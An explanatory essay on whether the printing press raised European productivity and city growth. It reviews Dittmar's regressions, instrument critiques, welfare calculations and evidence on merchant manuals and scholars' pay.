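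The ranges understate the uncertainty because they take the model as given. Estimated growth between 1810 and 1860 is 19% a decade in the simplest version of the model and 5% in the fuller version. In the fuller version, most of the difference comes from capital accumulation and from coal, which freed the economy from its dependence on land.

In Clark's series for England, which is built from wages, rents and returns on capital, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They also found that an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series created a false drop of 25 log points between 1540 and 1550, which is more than 200 times the effect of printing that a researcher would need to detect.

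Reconstructions of GDP per head don't settle the matter either. Bouscasse and colleagues cite Stephen Broadberry's estimates for Britain, which show slow but steady growth from 1270, long before printing. But income per head can rise without an increase in TFP, for example if people work more days a year.

Countries that printed more did not consistently grow faster. Italy had more printing cities than any other country in 1500, but Clark describes its economy in the following centuries as stagnant or declining. Clark cites an estimate that output per head in northern Italy fell by 0.12% a year between 1760 and 1855. The Dutch printed unusually many books per person and had the richest economy in Europe in the seventeenth century, but their wealth could also explain the printing, because rich townspeople buy more books. England, which had presses in only three cities in 1500, was the first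 country to industrialise.

Dittmar mentions one study that does find a connection. Joerg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden reported in 2008 that countries that produced more books had higher wages. However, their wage figures were partly simulated, and higher wages could have led countries to produce more books.

### What did buyers gain?

A price index can also miss gains to people who had never bought a book before. Suppose a merchant would pay up to ten days' wages for a particular text. A manuscript costs 21 days' wages, so the merchant goes without. When a printed copy becomes available for seven, the merchant buys it and gains the equivalent of three days' wages. An index weighted by spending in 1450 gives this purchase no weight, because the merchant spent nothing on books that year.

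Greenwood and Kopecky (2007) estimate this kind of gain for a modern invention in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*. They model a consumer who divides income between computers and everything else. In many standard models the first unit of any good is infinitely valuable, which would make the gain from a new good meaningless. They instead assume the first computer has a large but finite value, so consumers buy none when the price is too high. After fitting the model to American prices and spending, they calculate how much income someone in 2004 could lose and still be as well off as if computers had never existed.

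The estimated gain to consumers from computers is 2% to 3% of consumer spending, although computers, peripherals and software took only about 0.6% of that spending. The gain was thus three to five times what people spent on them. If the same ratio held for printed books, and books took 0.1% of income, the gain from books would be 0.3% to 0.5% of income.

That probably overstates the gain from books, because most of the gain from computers came from a fall in price. Computers of a given quality became more than 700 times cheaper, while spending on them rose from nothing to 0.6%. Using the average of those two shares, 0.3%, the simple formula gives 0.003 × ln 700, or about 2%. This matches the bottom of Greenwood and Kopecky's range without using their model. The same formula gives only the 0.06% calculated above for books, because they became only three times cheaper.

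The simple formula fails when a good has no close substitute. Greenwood and Kopecky estimate the gain from electricity at 92% of consumer spending, and in their model no amount of extra income would compensate someone today for going without it. Printed books did have substitutes, though slow ones. Thomas Platter, who later became a printer, recalled a school in the early 1500s where nobody owned a printed book. Teachers had to dictate each text before they could explain it, and pupils took home thick volumes of notes. Printed textbooks saved pupils hours of copying, a benefit that doesn't appear in anyone's spending.

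New foods show that a gain of this sort can be large and still barely appear in the usual figures. Real-wage indices suggest that European living standards stagnated before 1800. Hersh and Voth argue that these indices leave out sugar, tea and coffee, which became household goods through overseas trade. They estimate that by 1800 the average English person would have given up 10% or more of income to keep them. A later version of the paper, *Sweet Diversity*, notes that English working-class households spent nearly 10% of their budgets on these three goods. The gain was therefore large mainly because people spent so much on them. At the same ratio of gain to spending, printed books in 1500 would have been worth about 0.1% of income.

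### No effect, a small effect or a late one

Printing very likely had some effect on productivity, despite the missing evidence, because printers needed far less labour per copy than scribes did, which left workers free to do something else. However, the spillover to the rest of the economy could have been zero.

Printing's absence from the figures could also mean that its effect was too small for the data to show. The calculations above support this for the direct gain, which would be difficult to find even in modern statistics. Dittmar objects that Clark's argument includes no attempt to measure spillovers. For example, a merchant who uses a printed manual to learn how to convert currencies raises productivity in trade, not in printing. As an illustration, if trade made up 10% of the economy and such manuals raised its productivity by 5%, the aggregate gain would be 0.5%. That is more than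 four times the direct gain from cheaper books, but it would still be too small to detect given the uncertainty in the data.

The data rule out a large and rapid spillover in England. If printing had raised productivity there by 20% before 1600, wages in 1630 should have been about 20% higher than in 1300, when the population was the same size, but they were not.

Population growth is a poor explanation for why incomes didn't rise. Thomas Malthus argued that when incomes rise, people have more surviving children, until crowding on the land pushes wages back down. But Bouscasse and colleagues find that this process was very slow in England. Even a doubling of incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so it would have taken more than a century to erase half of any gain in wages.

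A third possibility is that printing raised productivity late and through other industries. English productivity most likely began to grow around 1600, about 150 years after Gutenberg, and Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and the spread of literacy among the plausible causes. The date is uncertain, and in their simple model the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%. Growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 adds up to about 0.4 log points. If printing was responsible for a tenth of that, it raised productivity by 4%, about 36 times the gain from cheaper books alone.

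Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction. The same period brought the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and a great expansion of trade, which helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

Clark is sceptical of such long delays, and argues in the 2012 review that even the 100 to 130 years between the early Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution are too long for one to have plausibly caused the other. Clark adds that the main inventors in textiles were craftsmen with little formal education, and that English productivity barely advanced between 1540 and 1760 despite a vast increase in printed material. The productivity argument is weaker if growth began in 1600, as the newer estimates indicate. The point about textile inventors is stronger, because a late effect of printing would require some way for knowledge in books to reach workshops.

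Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2023), in *Technology of cultural transmission I*, propose a way printing could have raised productivity that doesn't depend on technical knowledge. A large proportion of early printed books were religious, and they argue that these books taught rules of conduct that encouraged work and saving and helped strangers trust one another in trade. This would raise productivity a little in many industries at once, so the effect could not be separated from those of the period's other upheavals in national figures. Comparing cities within the same country offers a better chance of detecting it, because neighbouring cities shared many of those upheavals but did not all have a press.

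## Did cities with presses grow faster because of them?

Dittmar compared growth between 1500 and 1600 in cities that had a press by 1500 and similar cities that did not. The main difficulty is that printers chose where to settle, and they may have chosen cities that would have grown faster even without a press.

### Why count people?

Economic historians have no income figures for individual cities in this period, and wage series for only about 20. Only eight of those series reach back to the early 1400s, and all eight cities had a press by 1500, so their wage growth can't be compared with that of cities without presses.

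Dittmar therefore measures growth in population. The figures come from a database of about 2,200 cities by the historian Paul Bairoch and two colleagues. It includes suburbs and gives populations at hundred-year intervals up to 1700. A city's growth in the sixteenth century is thus the difference between its estimated populations in 1500 and 1600.

Population is a better indicator of prosperity for this period than it would be today. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for wages and work. Capitals were an exception because they also drew people for political reasons.

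Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, studied German-speaking cities with Bairoch's database and used a Prussian census of 1816–21 to check whether larger cities were more prosperous. Larger cities had more teachers per pupil, more property insured against fire, higher business taxes and more houses with stone walls. City size had no clear relation to the number of looms or merchants. The check supports using population as a measure of prosperity, though it covers only one country, three centuries after the press spread.

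Cantoni also shows how to convert population into productivity. Suppose a city's output is A × L^β × S^(1−β), where A is productivity, L is the number of people and S is something in fixed supply, such as space. People keep arriving until income per person falls back to its old level. In that case:

change in log population = change in log productivity ÷ (1 − β)

If β is 0.5, a productivity gain of 0.095 log points (10%) raises population by 0.19 log points (21%). Population growth then overstates the productivity gain by a factor of two.

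### What the comparisons show

Between 1500 and 1600, the 135 cities with presses grew by 0.27 log points on average, weighted by their population in 1500, and 319 other cities grew by 0.07. The gap was 0.20 overall but varied widely between countries. It was 0.51 in Spain and 0.95 in England, which had only two print cities, one of them London. It was just 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had 61 of the 135, and in the Netherlands print cities grew by 0.19 less than other cities.

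Dittmar attributes the Dutch result partly to war. Leiden, for example, lost a third of its people after a Spanish siege in 1572. But printed propaganda had helped spread the religious conflict behind these wars, so printing may have contributed to some of the damage. War explains less of Germany's small gap, because the Thirty Years War did not begin until 1618.

The main regression compares 495 cities to estimate how much faster those with presses grew than others in the same country. It controls for population in 1500, universities, Roman origins, status as a capital, sea ports, navigable rivers, editions printed per inhabitant, and whether the region's government protected property from arbitrary seizure.

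The estimated growth advantage of cities with presses is 0.19 log points, or 21%. This is close to the estimate for a navigable river in the same regression (0.18), about half that for an Atlantic port (0.34) and a fifth of that for being a capital (0.95). The controls barely change the raw gap, partly because their effects offset each other. Controlling for city size raises the estimate, since printers tended to settle in large cities, which typically grew slowly, while controlling for advantages such as being a capital lowers it.

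The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, is 0.06. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.07 to 0.31. Because this range excludes zero, economists call the result statistically significant.

A second method follows the same 202 cities from 1300 to 1800. It uses city fixed effects, which give each city its own baseline growth rate, to remove permanent influences on growth such as fertile surroundings. After 1500, print cities grew faster than their own baselines by 0.34 log points. The table also includes a third estimate, which uses distance from Mainz.

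| Method | Cities | Advantage 1400–1500 | Advantage 1500–1600 | 95% range, 1500–1600 | In percent, 1500–1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 495 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 21% |
| City fixed effects | 202 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 40% |
| Distance from Mainz | 410 | – | 0.58 | 0.01 to 1.15 | 79% |

The advantages are in log points, and the main regression's figure for 1400–1500 rests on 291 cities.

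Neither of the first two methods finds a significant advantage between 1400 and 1500. This is weak evidence that printers did not simply pick cities that were already growing fast. The estimate of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.08, so the true advantage before 1500 could have been as large as 0.23. If we treat the estimates for the two centuries as independent, the rise from 0.07 to 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.10 and is not significant either.

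There is also little sign that cities with busier presses grew more. Editions per inhabitant are only weakly linked to growth in the main regression, and not at all among the 202 cities. Dittmar infers that pamphlets, price lists and other local printing, which the catalogues mostly miss, mattered more than books. Alternatively, having a press may have been a sign of some other advantage.

Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019) identify one such advantage in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*. Towns that installed public mechanical clocks early were also more likely to get presses early, perhaps because they had become centres of technical skill. These towns might have grown after 1500 even without a press. Dittmar tested a related idea in German-speaking areas and found that cities near metalworking districts or iron mills were no more likely to get a press. If technical skill caused the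 growth, skilled towns should also have grown faster before 1500, unless their skills became valuable only later.

Dittmar uses the 0.19 estimate to calculate that printing accounted for 18% of city growth between 1500 and 1600. Of the 495 cities, 135 (27%) had a press. The average city, without weighting for size, grew by 0.27 log points, or 31%. Printing added 21 percentage points to growth in 27% of the cities, so its share of average growth is:

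(135 ÷ 495) × 21% ÷ 31% ≈ 18%

The same calculation in log points gives 19%. Either way, the figure is for the average city, so Venice counts no more than a small market town. The calculation also assumes that presses did not slow growth in cities without them.

### Using distance from Mainz to identify cause

Controls remove only recorded differences between cities. An instrumental variable gets around this problem by using a factor that shifts adoption but should affect the outcome only through adoption. Dittmar uses straight-line distance from Mainz, because early printers carried the technique, a trade secret, outward from there. If being near Mainz did not otherwise affect a city's growth, using distance is somewhat like assigning presses to cities at random.

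The estimate combines two measured relationships:

1. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by 1500 by about four percentage points.
2. Doubling the distance also lowered its growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.02 log points.
3. If distance affected growth only through presses, then a change of 0.04 in the chance of having a press was worth 0.02 log points. A press was therefore worth 0.02 ÷ 0.04, or 0.5 log points.

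The unrounded estimate is 0.58 log points, or 79%. By the earlier calculation, printing would then account for about 69% of city growth, close to the 68% that Dittmar reports as the upper end of the range. Calculated in log points, the share would be 59%.

The paper's abstract gives another figure, that print cities grew "60% faster" than similar cities. If similar cities grew by 31%, print cities would have grown by about 50%, a lead of 19 percentage points. In an earlier article for the website VoxEU, however, Dittmar reported a lead of 60 percentage points from the Mainz method, so anyone quoting the abstract should check which is meant.

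The method divides one small number by another, so a small error in the first has a large effect on the result. If being twice as far from Mainz reduced a city's population by 1.6% over the century for some reason other than printing, the estimate would fall from 0.58 to 0.19.

Dittmar checked for signs that distance from Mainz affected growth other than through printing. Cities nearer Mainz were no more likely to have had a university in 1450, and distance had no significant link to growth between 1400 and 1500. But the estimated link for that century, −0.05, is larger than the −0.03 found after 1500, and it is not significant because its standard error is four times as large. In an earlier version of the analysis, which compared cities only within countries, the link had the opposite sign and was also not significant. The growth figures before 1500 are therefore too imprecise to rule out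 the small direct effect that would undo the result.

As placebo tests, Dittmar also repeated the analysis with distance from five other cities. These cities did not control the secret of printing, so distance from them should not show an effect. The t statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 1.96 counts as significant.

| Distance from | Estimated effect of a press (log points) | Implied standard error | t statistic |
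|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 0.58 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Venice | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Amsterdam | −3.00 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Wittenberg | 2.21 | 3.5 | 0.64 |
| London | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| Paris | −14.25 | 119 | 0.12 |

Only Mainz gives a significant result, but most of the placebo tests are uninformative. An effect of −14.25 log points would mean that a press divided a city's population by about 1.5 million. Estimates become this absurd when an instrument hardly predicts adoption, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The tests support the claim that presses spread from Mainz, but they don't show that Mainz affected city growth only through printing.

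Distance from Venice gives a more informative estimate. Its standard error is about 0.15, half that of the Mainz estimate, so distance from Venice must predict adoption fairly well. The estimate of 0.08 is compatible with no effect and with the 0.19 from the main regression, but hardly with 0.58.

Shifts in trade are another plausible explanation for the faster growth of cities with presses. Mainz lies on the Rhine, and European commerce was moving from the Mediterranean towards the Atlantic and the north-west. Cities near the Rhine may have gained from this with or without presses. Dittmar controls for ports, rivers, latitude and longitude, and still finds an effect of 0.67 after excluding Italy, where the prosperous north was also nearer to Mainz than the south. The evidence on growth before 1500 can't rule out the trade explanation, because much of the shift came later.

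Distance from Mainz might also pick up any effect of Protestantism on city growth. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, used the same instrument and estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were 52 percentage points more likely to become Protestant. But Cantoni followed 272 German-speaking cities from 1300 to 1900 and found practically no difference in growth between Protestant and Catholic ones. Controlling for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, also leaves Dittmar's results almost unchanged.

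### Objections to the instrument itself

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz held printing back for long. By 1480, more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries had presses, so a town that wanted a printer in the 1490s could look for one much closer than Mainz. Zhao knew of no earlier paper that had re-examined research using distance from Mainz as an instrument. The *European Review of Economic History* has since accepted a revised version of the critique.

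Zhao's statistical objection is based on the resemblance between neighbouring places. In computer simulations, Zhao placed a "true centre" and a "false centre" at random on a map and made an outcome depend only on distance from the true one. Distance from the false centre still appeared to have a significant effect in 94% of trials. Zhao found a similar result in real data on the Reformation after replacing distance from Wittenberg with distance from 25 other places, including a random point in the Black Forest and Karl Marx's birthplace. Distance from 24 of them also seemed to predict which cities became Protestant.

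The figure of 94% probably exaggerates the problem for printing. The simulated outcomes contained no random variation, which makes even a loose resemblance between two patterns look significant, and the simulated regressions lacked the controls for latitude and longitude that Dittmar's include. But Zhao points out that these controls make the results harder to interpret, because a city's latitude and longitude already determine its distance from Mainz. The regression can separate the effects of coordinates and distance only by assuming a particular mathematical form for each.

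Researchers also disagree about how well an instrument must predict adoption. The usual measure is the F statistic, which is 20.7 for distance from Mainz. This passes the traditional threshold of 10 but not the threshold of 100 that Zhao cites from more recent work by the econometrician David Lee and colleagues. By the stricter standard, a t statistic of 2.03 would not be significant.

The Mainz estimate of 0.58 is also suspiciously large, twice the 0.29 that a simple regression gives for a comparable group of cities. Dittmar's preferred explanation is that the presence of a press is a crude measure of a city's print culture. If cities near Mainz developed richer print cultures, distance from Mainz may capture differences that a yes-or-no variable misses. Another explanation is that cities near Mainz gained more from printing than cities elsewhere, in which case 0.58 would not apply to the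 rest of Europe. Distance may also have affected growth other than through printing. Since the data can't distinguish between these explanations, the 0.19 from the main regression is a safer starting point, even though it depends on the recorded controls being sufficient.

### The advantage was in the ports

The growth advantage of print cities came mostly from a few seaports. The table divides the 202 cities into 45 ports, 16 of them with presses, and 157 other cities, 67 with presses. The figures are in log points.

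| Century | All cities | Ports | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

An advantage of 1.39 log points means that the growth factor (final size divided by initial size) of ports with presses was about four times that of comparable ports without them. Ports made up 19% of the print cities but contributed more than three quarters of the combined effect (0.19 × 1.39 ≈ 0.26, compared with 0.81 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08 for the other print cities).

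Dittmar expected ports to gain most from printing, because printed manuals taught skills such as currency conversion that were most valuable in long-distance trade. Printers don't seem to have set up in ports because they were booming, since ports were less likely than other cities to get a press. The result also holds without the English cities, so London doesn't explain it. Atlantic ports had no significant advantage over other ports once the regression controlled for printing.

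Sixteen cities is still a very small sample, and ocean trade with Asia and the Americas expanded in the sixteenth century. A port well placed for this trade could have grown enormously for reasons the controls miss. The 95% range for the port effect runs from 0.57 to 2.21, or less than double to about nine times.

The result for other cities is uncertain too. An estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15 is compatible with an effect of up to 0.39, so printing may have helped inland cities. But the other estimates for these cities are all close to zero, and none is evidence of a benefit. If the port result is causal, the press was most valuable where cheap water transport and distant markets already existed, and a forecast based on the average effect would not reflect that condition.

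### Did the advantage last?

From 1500 to 1800, print cities grew by 0.43 log points and other cities by 0.36, again weighted by population, so the raw lead of print cities shrinks to 0.07. The regression estimate instead rises from 0.19 in 1600 to 0.26 in 1700 and 0.30 in 1800, so nearly two thirds of the gain came in the first century.

Most of the difference comes from city size. In this group, print cities averaged 22,000 inhabitants in 1500 and the others 6,400. According to the regression, a city 3.4 times as large as another would have grown about 0.8 log points less over the three centuries, whether or not it had a press. Print cities therefore grew quickly for their size, even though they barely outgrew the rest.

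Adjusting for size is appropriate when estimating the effect of a press, but errors in the population figures could distort the adjustment. If a historian overestimates a city's population in 1500, its later growth will seem slower than it was. Such errors exaggerate the tendency of large cities to grow slowly. Because print cities were large, the regression would then underestimate how much they would have grown without a press, and so overestimate the effect of the press.

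### How reliable are the populations and the error margins?

Zhao considers early population figures unreliable or badly incomplete, and cites a critical review of Bairoch's database by the historian Jan de Vries. *Paul Bairoch*, a set of slides from IROWS, a research institute at the University of California, Riverside, gives margins of error for Bairoch's population density estimates of about 20% for 1300–1500 and 10% for 1550–1800.

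Random errors of this size would largely cancel out. If each of 135 city populations were off by about 20%, the average would be off by 20% ÷ √135, or 1.7%. Errors that affect many cities in the same direction are more serious. Bairoch estimates that density rose from 100–115 people per hectare before 1500 to 175–190 after 1550. If a historian multiplied a city's area by these densities, a city that had not expanded would seem to grow by about 70%. This would bias the comparison between cities with and without presses only if historians relied on area more for one group than for the other. Small cities probably have the fewest tax records, and most of them had no press, so the most likely result is that their growth looks too fast and the effect of printing looks too small.

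According to IROWS's *Bairoch vs. De Vries*, Bairoch's database and the separate one compiled by De Vries differ by only 0.6% in their total populations for 91 large cities between 1700 and 1800. This agreement supports the figures for large cities in the eighteenth century, but not those for small cities in 1500. De Vries's figures also begin in 1500, so they can't show whether print cities were already growing faster before they had presses. Researchers could repeat the analysis with the newer dataset in Buringh's *European urban population, 700–2000* (2021), but it fills gaps with estimates tailored to each city, which could hide the changes in growth that the analysis is meant to detect.

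Similarity between neighbours also affects the standard errors. If a good harvest or a new trade route lifts ten nearby cities together, they provide less evidence than ten unrelated cities, and a calculation that treats them as independent will make the result look too certain. Morgan Kelly showed this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* by running regressions on artificial data in which nearby places resembled each other but the two variables were unrelated. Even modest similarity produced t statistics that were far too high.

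Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applies simple checks for geographical trends to 25 leading studies. The checks typically cut the reported effects by more than half and left most of the well-known results insignificant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) develops a new regression method for such data. Both papers concern links between the distant past and the present, while Dittmar's main results span a single century. But city growth also tends to cluster geographically.

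Dittmar partly allows for this. The standard errors in the main regression allow cities in the same country to resemble each other, but not cities on opposite sides of a border, such as Strasbourg and Basel. The standard errors in the analysis of 202 cities treat each city as separate, after removing shocks common to a whole country. The main estimate of 0.19 could survive a moderate correction, since its standard error would have to grow by 60% before it lost significance. The 0.34 estimate would lose significance if its standard error grew by 16%, and the 0.58 estimate would lose it with an increase of about 4%.

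### Did Europe gain, or did people move?

A faster-growing city may be attracting people from other cities. In 1500, the 135 print cities had 3.2 million inhabitants and the 319 others had 2.3 million. If a quarter of a million people had moved from the other cities to the print cities, the print cities would have grown by 8% and the others would have shrunk by 11%. That alone would produce the whole gap of 0.19 log points without increasing the total population of Europe's cities.

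Dittmar assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere and reports supporting evidence in an appendix. Most Europeans lived in the countryside, so cities with presses could have drawn migrants from there without shrinking other towns. But Europe as a whole would have gained only if those migrants produced more in the city than they had on the land.

The comparison could also understate the total effect of printing if people in cities without presses benefited from books printed elsewhere. Dittmar argues that this benefit was limited because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. The large collection of fifteenth-century books in Munich holds a much smaller share of the editions from distant cities than from nearby ones, even among books in Latin, which scholars everywhere could read. Printers in Strasbourg usually reprinted works from Wittenberg instead of importing them. But Zhao's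 later research on the book market from 1450 to 1550 found extensive trade between cities, with printers specialising in different books. If Zhao is right, the benefits were less local than Dittmar's explanation requires.

The city results are compatible with printing having no visible effect on national productivity. With Cantoni's example value for β, the print cities' population advantage of 0.19 log points implies that they were about 10% more productive. Their 3.2 million inhabitants were less than 5% of Western Europe's roughly 70 million people. If they earned the average income, the gain to the whole economy was about 0.5%, and if they earned twice the average, about 0.9%. Both figures are several times the direct gain from cheaper books, but spread over a century they come to less than 0.01% a year, which is far too small to detect in the productivity estimates for the period.

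## Through which channels did printing affect the economy, and how long did each take?

Dittmar attributes the growth of ports with presses to printed books that taught merchants to calculate, convert currencies and keep accounts. Printing may also have affected the economy by spreading technical knowledge, raising the rewards for scientific work, and changing religion and politics. Some of these effects appeared within thirty years of Gutenberg's invention, while others took three centuries.

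### Books for merchants

The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic, appeared in 1478 and was written for young men who "look forward to mercantile pursuits". Many more commercial arithmetics followed. They taught through worked problems about payments, exchange rates, interest and shares of profit. Suppose, for example, that one partner puts 300 ducats into a venture for twelve months and another puts in 200 for six. A student would multiply each sum by the number of months, which gives 3,600 and 1,200, and divide the profit in that ratio. The partners would receive 120 and 40 ducats from a profit of 160.

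In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in his *Summa*. A merchant using this method records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. A merchant who pays 50 ducats for wool adds 50 to the wool account and subtracts 50 from the cash account. Total debits must equal total credits, so a difference between them reveals a mistake.

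Merchants' manuals then spread these methods. They combined arithmetic and accounting with advice on business practice, and some included tables for working out interest, tariffs and transport costs. According to Dittmar, printers issued hundreds of different manuals between 1480 and 1550. Even 200 manuals at 500 copies each would have put 100,000 copies into circulation. Output grew quickly at first, but by the late 1500s growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

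Printed news also helped merchants. Rubin cites Chilosi and Volckart's finding that, before the Reformation, news-sheets with financial information had linked markets more closely.

The number of printers partly determined how quickly business books reached readers. In *New Media and Competition*, a 2019 discussion paper they summarise in their article for LSE, Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered. At the general rate of decline of 1.7% a year, the same fall would have taken about 17 years. Prices fell even more when a city went from one printer to several.

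Printers who could no longer compete on price alone tried to offer different books from their rivals. Where competition in business education increased, textbooks for merchants suddenly became more available, and historical records show more people with notable careers in middle-class occupations. CORDIS's *Information Technology and Institutions Supporting Human Capital Accumulation and Exchange*, a report on Dittmar's EU-funded research, adds that competition among technical printers spread mathematical knowledge and promoted local development.

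This evidence fits Dittmar's explanation, but counts of manuals show only what merchants could read, not how many of them changed the way they did business. Commercial growth could also have led to the printing of more manuals, because printers had good reason to start selling business books where commerce was already expanding.

### Which books went with growth?

If printing helped cities by spreading useful knowledge, then cities that printed practical books should have grown faster than cities that printed sermons. Baten and van Zanden's 2008 study of book production and wages could not test this because it counted all books together. A high total might reflect useful knowledge, but also widespread literacy or spending on entertainment.

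Queiró's *Knowledge and Growth* (2018) separates books by subject. It uses library records of 5.5 million books, including new editions and reprints, from ten countries between 1450 and 1800. Baten and van Zanden used fewer than 630,000. Italy is missing because its national libraries did not belong to the catalogue network that supplied the records.

Queiró assumed that a city absorbs the knowledge in its new books gradually, at 10% of the remaining stock each year, so that it absorbs more than 90% within 25 years. The knowledge still to be absorbed in a given year is:

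sum over all earlier years of (books per inhabitant printed that year × 0.9^years since then)

Queiró then tested whether a city grew faster in periods when this stock was larger. Like Dittmar's analysis of 202 cities, the test compares each city with itself over time and controls for shocks that hit a whole country.

Cities grew faster after printing more books. A city at the 75th percentile of book production, among cities that printed any, grew by 0.17 log points (19%) more per century than a city that printed none. This is close to Dittmar's main estimate of 0.19 log points, although the two studies use different methods and periods.

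The table shows how strongly books on particular subjects were associated with growth, after controlling for the other subjects. A coefficient of 0.2 means that doubling a city's stock of books on a subject is associated with at most 0.14 log points of extra growth per century.

| Subject | Coefficient | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| Business and finance together | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
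| Finance alone | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Business alone | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Medicine | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| History and current events | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Geology | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| Chemistry | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 |

Books on religion and literature, which made up most of the total, had no reliable link to growth. This makes it less likely that growing cities just printed more of everything. But a city with expanding trade or industry could still have bought more books on finance and technology before it attracted more people.

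The result for business books seems to contradict the story about merchants' manuals, since Queiró's business category includes accounting and commercial arithmetic. Queiró suggests that managerial knowledge mattered little before large corporations arose in the late nineteenth century. But Dittmar found in earlier work on books printed between 1450 and 1600 that business books in particular were correlated with city growth. The two findings are compatible, because Queiró's range for business books is wide enough to include a strong positive link. The gap between finance and business could also be due to chance, since the difference is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.19 if we treat the two estimates as independent.

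The subject data are also thin, with a subject listed for only 12% of the records (21% in England and 9% in Germany). Queiró scaled up the counts to correct for this, which works only if the classified books are typical of the rest. London printers produced 93% of England's books, so where a book was printed is a poor guide to where people read it. The method finds no link between books and growth in England, but this leaves the link largely untested in the first country to industrialise.

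### Why technical books came so late

Religious books made up as much as 80% of output in the first decade of printing and again in the 1520s. Science, medicine, technology and agriculture together accounted for about 5% of books in the fifteenth century and only about 12% in the late eighteenth. Books on technology and agriculture began to multiply only after 1750, three hundred years after Gutenberg. Books on business and finance also became much more common in the eighteenth century, although merchants' manuals had been available since the fifteenth.

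Printing was probably a poor way to spread industrial skills in its first centuries. New techniques mostly spread when skilled workers moved, as type casting had. It was hard to learn from a written recipe how molten metal should look and behave, whereas a merchant could learn how to divide profits by studying a page of worked examples.

Technical books could have contributed little to city growth in the sixteenth century because cities printed so few of them before 1750, although technology has one of the highest coefficients in Queiró's table. When technical books did multiply, the link between total book production and city growth almost vanished, with a coefficient of 0.01 for 1750–1800, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 in the other periods. Technical books may still have helped in those years, since Queiró did not report separate estimates by subject for each period, but the overall pattern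 gives no sign of it.

Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found contrary evidence. They used the number of subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the large French reference work of the Enlightenment, to measure how many knowledgeable readers each French city had. Queiró reports that cities with more subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850, but not before. The results may differ partly because subscriptions show where readers lived, whereas Queiró's data show where printers worked. Printers in Paris produced 74% of French books, many of which must have gone to readers elsewhere.

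A comparison of academies provides some further evidence that the kind of knowledge mattered. In *Early Modern Academies, Universities and Growth*, Zanardello finds that cities with scientific academies grew persistently faster, while literary academies had no long-term effect. This supports a link between science and growth, but printed books may not have been the channel.

### What happened to scholars' pay

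Printing affected the rewards for scientific work much sooner. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar 2019), a preliminary paper, uses about 8,000 yearly salary records from seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. The median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing, and this rose to twice as much after presses reached Italy in the late 1460s and 1470s.

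Professors earned this money through higher salaries and better posts, not from selling books. Rival printers copied successful works freely, and testimony to the Venetian authorities in 1496 described competitors who obtained stolen proofs and finished a pirated edition before the original. But a printed book could make its author famous, and universities competed for famous professors because they attracted students. Galileo rushed his telescope discoveries into print in 1610 for fear that someone else would publish first, and left a professorship at Padua to become court mathematician in Florence.

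Professors of scientific subjects such as medicine, astronomy and mathematics received the largest pay increases. The difference also appears within individual universities. A professor's pay typically rose after he published a scientific work. Before printing, the trend had favoured teachers of classical languages and literature. Printers also rushed to publish the classics at first, but by 1472 they had produced more than they could sell, which gave them a reason to try other subjects.

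Timing strengthens the case, because pay began to rise before Columbus reached the Americas in 1492 and before the Reformation began in 1517. Neither event can have started the increase. Similarly, among 21,586 graduates of German universities, the chances of a scientific career were not increasing before printing, but began to increase between its arrival and the Reformation.

However, Italian university cities all got presses at about the same time, so there is no group without printing to compare them with. Another change around 1470, such as fiercer competition between Italian states for experts, could have produced the same pattern. Publishing also may not have caused the higher pay, because a professor whose reputation was already rising would have been more likely both to publish and to get a raise.

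The direct effect on the economy was tiny in any case. Leaving out Bologna, where few salaries survive, Dittmar has 7,543 salaries for 302 university-years, or about 25 professors per university. Doubling their pay could not have noticeably affected national income. The change would have mattered for growth only if it encouraged discoveries that other people put to use. Using a catalogue of 1,323 major innovations and discoveries made between 1200 and 1650, Dittmar finds that university cities became centres of science and invention after printing arrived.

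Cheaper books also helped some people without money or connections. Thomas Platter, the former pupil who described lessons without printed books, began formal schooling at 18. He later worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, learned Hebrew and Greek from them, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer. But wage data don't clearly show that such opportunities were widespread. Dittmar's 2011 paper reports that skilled workers' wages rose relative to unskilled workers' wages after cities got presses, while the 2019 paper finds that the gap stayed stable.

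### Religion and politics

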